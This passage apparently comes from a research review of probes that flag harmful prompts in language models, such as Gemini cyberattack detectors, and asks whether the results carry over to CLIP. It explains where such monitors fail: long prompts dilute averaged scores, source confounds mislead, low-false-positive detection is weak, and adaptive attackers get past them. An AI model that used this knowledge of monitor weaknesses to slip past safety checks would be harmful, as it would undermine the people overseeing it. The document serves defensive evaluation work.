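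Datasets with a single label explain at most part of the gap. On five datasets with a reasonable mix of harmful and harmless prompts, accuracy was still 12.5 points lower when the tested dataset was left out of training. Labels in a mixed dataset can also correlate with how the prompts were collected, for instance if its creators wrote the harmless prompts themselves and copied the harmful ones from a forum.

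### One direction per domain

*Safe-Unsafe Concept Separation Emerges from a Single Direction* seems to support the opposite conclusion. Ermellino, Malandri and colleagues (2026) fitted linear probes to four small language models and four text encoders, including BERT. The encoders are relevant here because they are closer in size to CLIP's text encoder than chatbots are. F1 was often above 0.9 in areas such as finance and law, but in the 0.7s for social media and subtle hate speech.

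However, "single direction" here means one direction for each domain. Ermellino and colleagues fitted a new probe for every domain and language, typically on 500 examples, and tested it on other examples from the same domain. They argue that "safe" and "unsafe" mean different things in different settings. Their results are therefore compatible with Fomin's, because a hyperplane can work well in the domain it was trained on even if no single direction works in all domains.

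### Appending an instruction to classify

If a language model already has the relevant knowledge, an extra instruction might make it easier for a probe to detect. David and Fomin (2026), in *Prompted to Discriminate*, appended a short instruction after the user's message and fitted the probe to the vector at the end of that instruction. The model processes the instruction using a temporary copy of its internal state, so its answer to the user doesn't change and the method adds little computation.

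They compared the effect of appending several texts on three models, each time leaving one dataset out of training. They ranked the harmful prompts in each left-out dataset against one shared pool of harmless prompts, so they could include datasets with no harmless prompts. Differences in calibration between the separately fitted probes can still affect the results, so the changes in AUROC are more reliable than the absolute values. The table shows the average change in AUROC, in points, compared with appending nothing.

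| Appended text | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3.5-9B | Gemma-4-12B |
|---|---|---|---|
| An unrelated fact | −0.14 | +0.07 | +1.29 |
| An instruction to read carefully | −0.44 | +0.76 | +0.61 |
| An instruction to classify the input as A or B | +3.61 | +1.18 | +2.71 |
| An instruction to classify it as malicious or benign | +3.82 | +0.59 | +3.23 |

Appending a request for a classification helped by up to about 4 points, and the meaningless labels A and B worked about as well as the real ones, so the gain is not due to words like "malicious". It is smaller than the 8 to 17 points in Fomin's study, though the models and measures differ.

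On Gemma, David and Fomin also computed the difference between the mean vectors of harmful and harmless prompts for each source. These directions were nearly perpendicular when no text was appended to the prompts, with an average cosine of 0.18, but the cosine rose to 0.90 when an instruction to classify was added. How strongly the sources share a harmful direction within the same model therefore depends on where and how the probe is applied.

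AUROC does not show a difference between the two classification instructions that appears at low false-positive rates. At a 1% false-positive rate, the Llama probe caught an average of 31% of harmful prompts with no appended text, 22% with the A/B instruction and 51% with the real labels. The A/B instruction improved the overall ranking but reduced detection at this rate. This can happen because AUROC counts every pair of harmful and harmless prompts equally, while the threshold for a 1% false-positive rate depends on the few harmless prompts with the highest scores. On AdvBench, even with an AUROC of 0.98, Gemma's probe without appended text caught only 21% of harmful requests at the same false-positive rate.

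David and Fomin both work for Zenity, a company that sells security for AI agents. Zenity Labs, its research arm, called testing on unseen data "by far the most important part of this research" in a post about the 18-dataset study. Because the company has an interest in showing that its probes work, the gains from the appended text warrant a little more caution than the drop on unseen datasets. Fomin has released the code for the dataset tests, so others can check them.

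### Probes for Gemini

In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) developed probes of this kind to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. They trained the probes on short prompts and tested them on, among other things, prompts of up to about a million tokens that consisted mostly of harmless code. Their findings informed the probes that Google deployed with Gemini.

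| Detector | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | Long harmless prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, average over tokens | 13.7% | 99.1% | 0.5% |
| Linear probe, maximum of a moving average | 11.4% | 1.7% | 13.6% |
| Attention probe | 10.0% | 87.9% | 0.0% |
| Attention probe, maximum over short windows | 8.6% | 3.0% | 1.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, asked to classify | 8.6% | 6.1% | 0.7% |

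The first probe fails on long prompts because it averages scores over all tokens. A 100-token request that adds 10 points to the score of each of its tokens raises the average of a 900,000-token prompt by only about 0.001. Taking the maximum of a moving average solves this, but it gives harmless text many more chances to produce one high score. That version flagged 75% of harmless multi-turn conversations about security. The best compromise was a nonlinear probe that takes a weighted average within windows of ten tokens and uses the highest result.

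Kramár and colleagues chose each threshold on validation data from a different distribution than the test data, as an operator would have to. They gave false alarms on ordinary traffic ten times as much weight as missed attacks, because attacks are rare. They got the best overall results by combining two detectors, relying on the probe for clear cases and a language model for uncertain ones. Passing about 8% of prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash gave a lower error than either detector alone, although the error bars are wide.

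This is good evidence that probes can be useful in practice despite distribution shift. It is weaker evidence for linear probes, since the linear probe that averages over tokens did worse than every attention probe in the table. Kramár and colleagues also found that their methods did little against attackers who adapt to the detector.

### Which results apply to CLIP

Results from language models don't necessarily apply to CLIP. CLIP's text encoder is much smaller, with 12 layers, while Llama-3.1-8B has 32 and represents each token with a vector more than five times as long. CLIP also learned from captions and was never trained to answer questions, so its vectors may contain less information about what a user intends. That would make it harder to distinguish a harmless use of an alarming word from a harmful one.

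On the other hand, the task may be easier for image prompts. The word "naked" in an image prompt usually describes what will be in the picture, whereas whether a chatbot request containing "kill" is harmful depends on the user's intention. A probe that works like a word list could therefore transfer better between sets of image prompts than between sets of chatbot requests. Only a test on CLIP can show which of these differences matters more.

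The appended instruction has no clear counterpart in CLIP, which doesn't follow instructions and would treat "classify this input" as part of the caption. The extra words would also use up some of the 75 token positions available for the prompt. CLIP prompts are too short for a signal to be diluted over hundreds of thousands of tokens, but averaging over all token embeddings could still weaken the signal from one unsafe phrase.

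Probes can confuse source with label because of how researchers assemble their data, regardless of the type of model. The problem applies equally to CLIP studies that take benign prompts from one collection of captions and unsafe prompts from somewhere else, as SafeGuider did. CLIP may even be especially good at telling such collections apart, because its training encourages it to represent visual style.

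Researchers could easily adapt Fomin's source classifier by fitting a linear classifier to the CLIP embeddings of two harmless collections, such as COCO captions and harmless gallery prompts. If it separates them almost perfectly, then a probe's equally good separation of COCO captions from unsafe gallery prompts is no evidence that the probe detects unsafe content.
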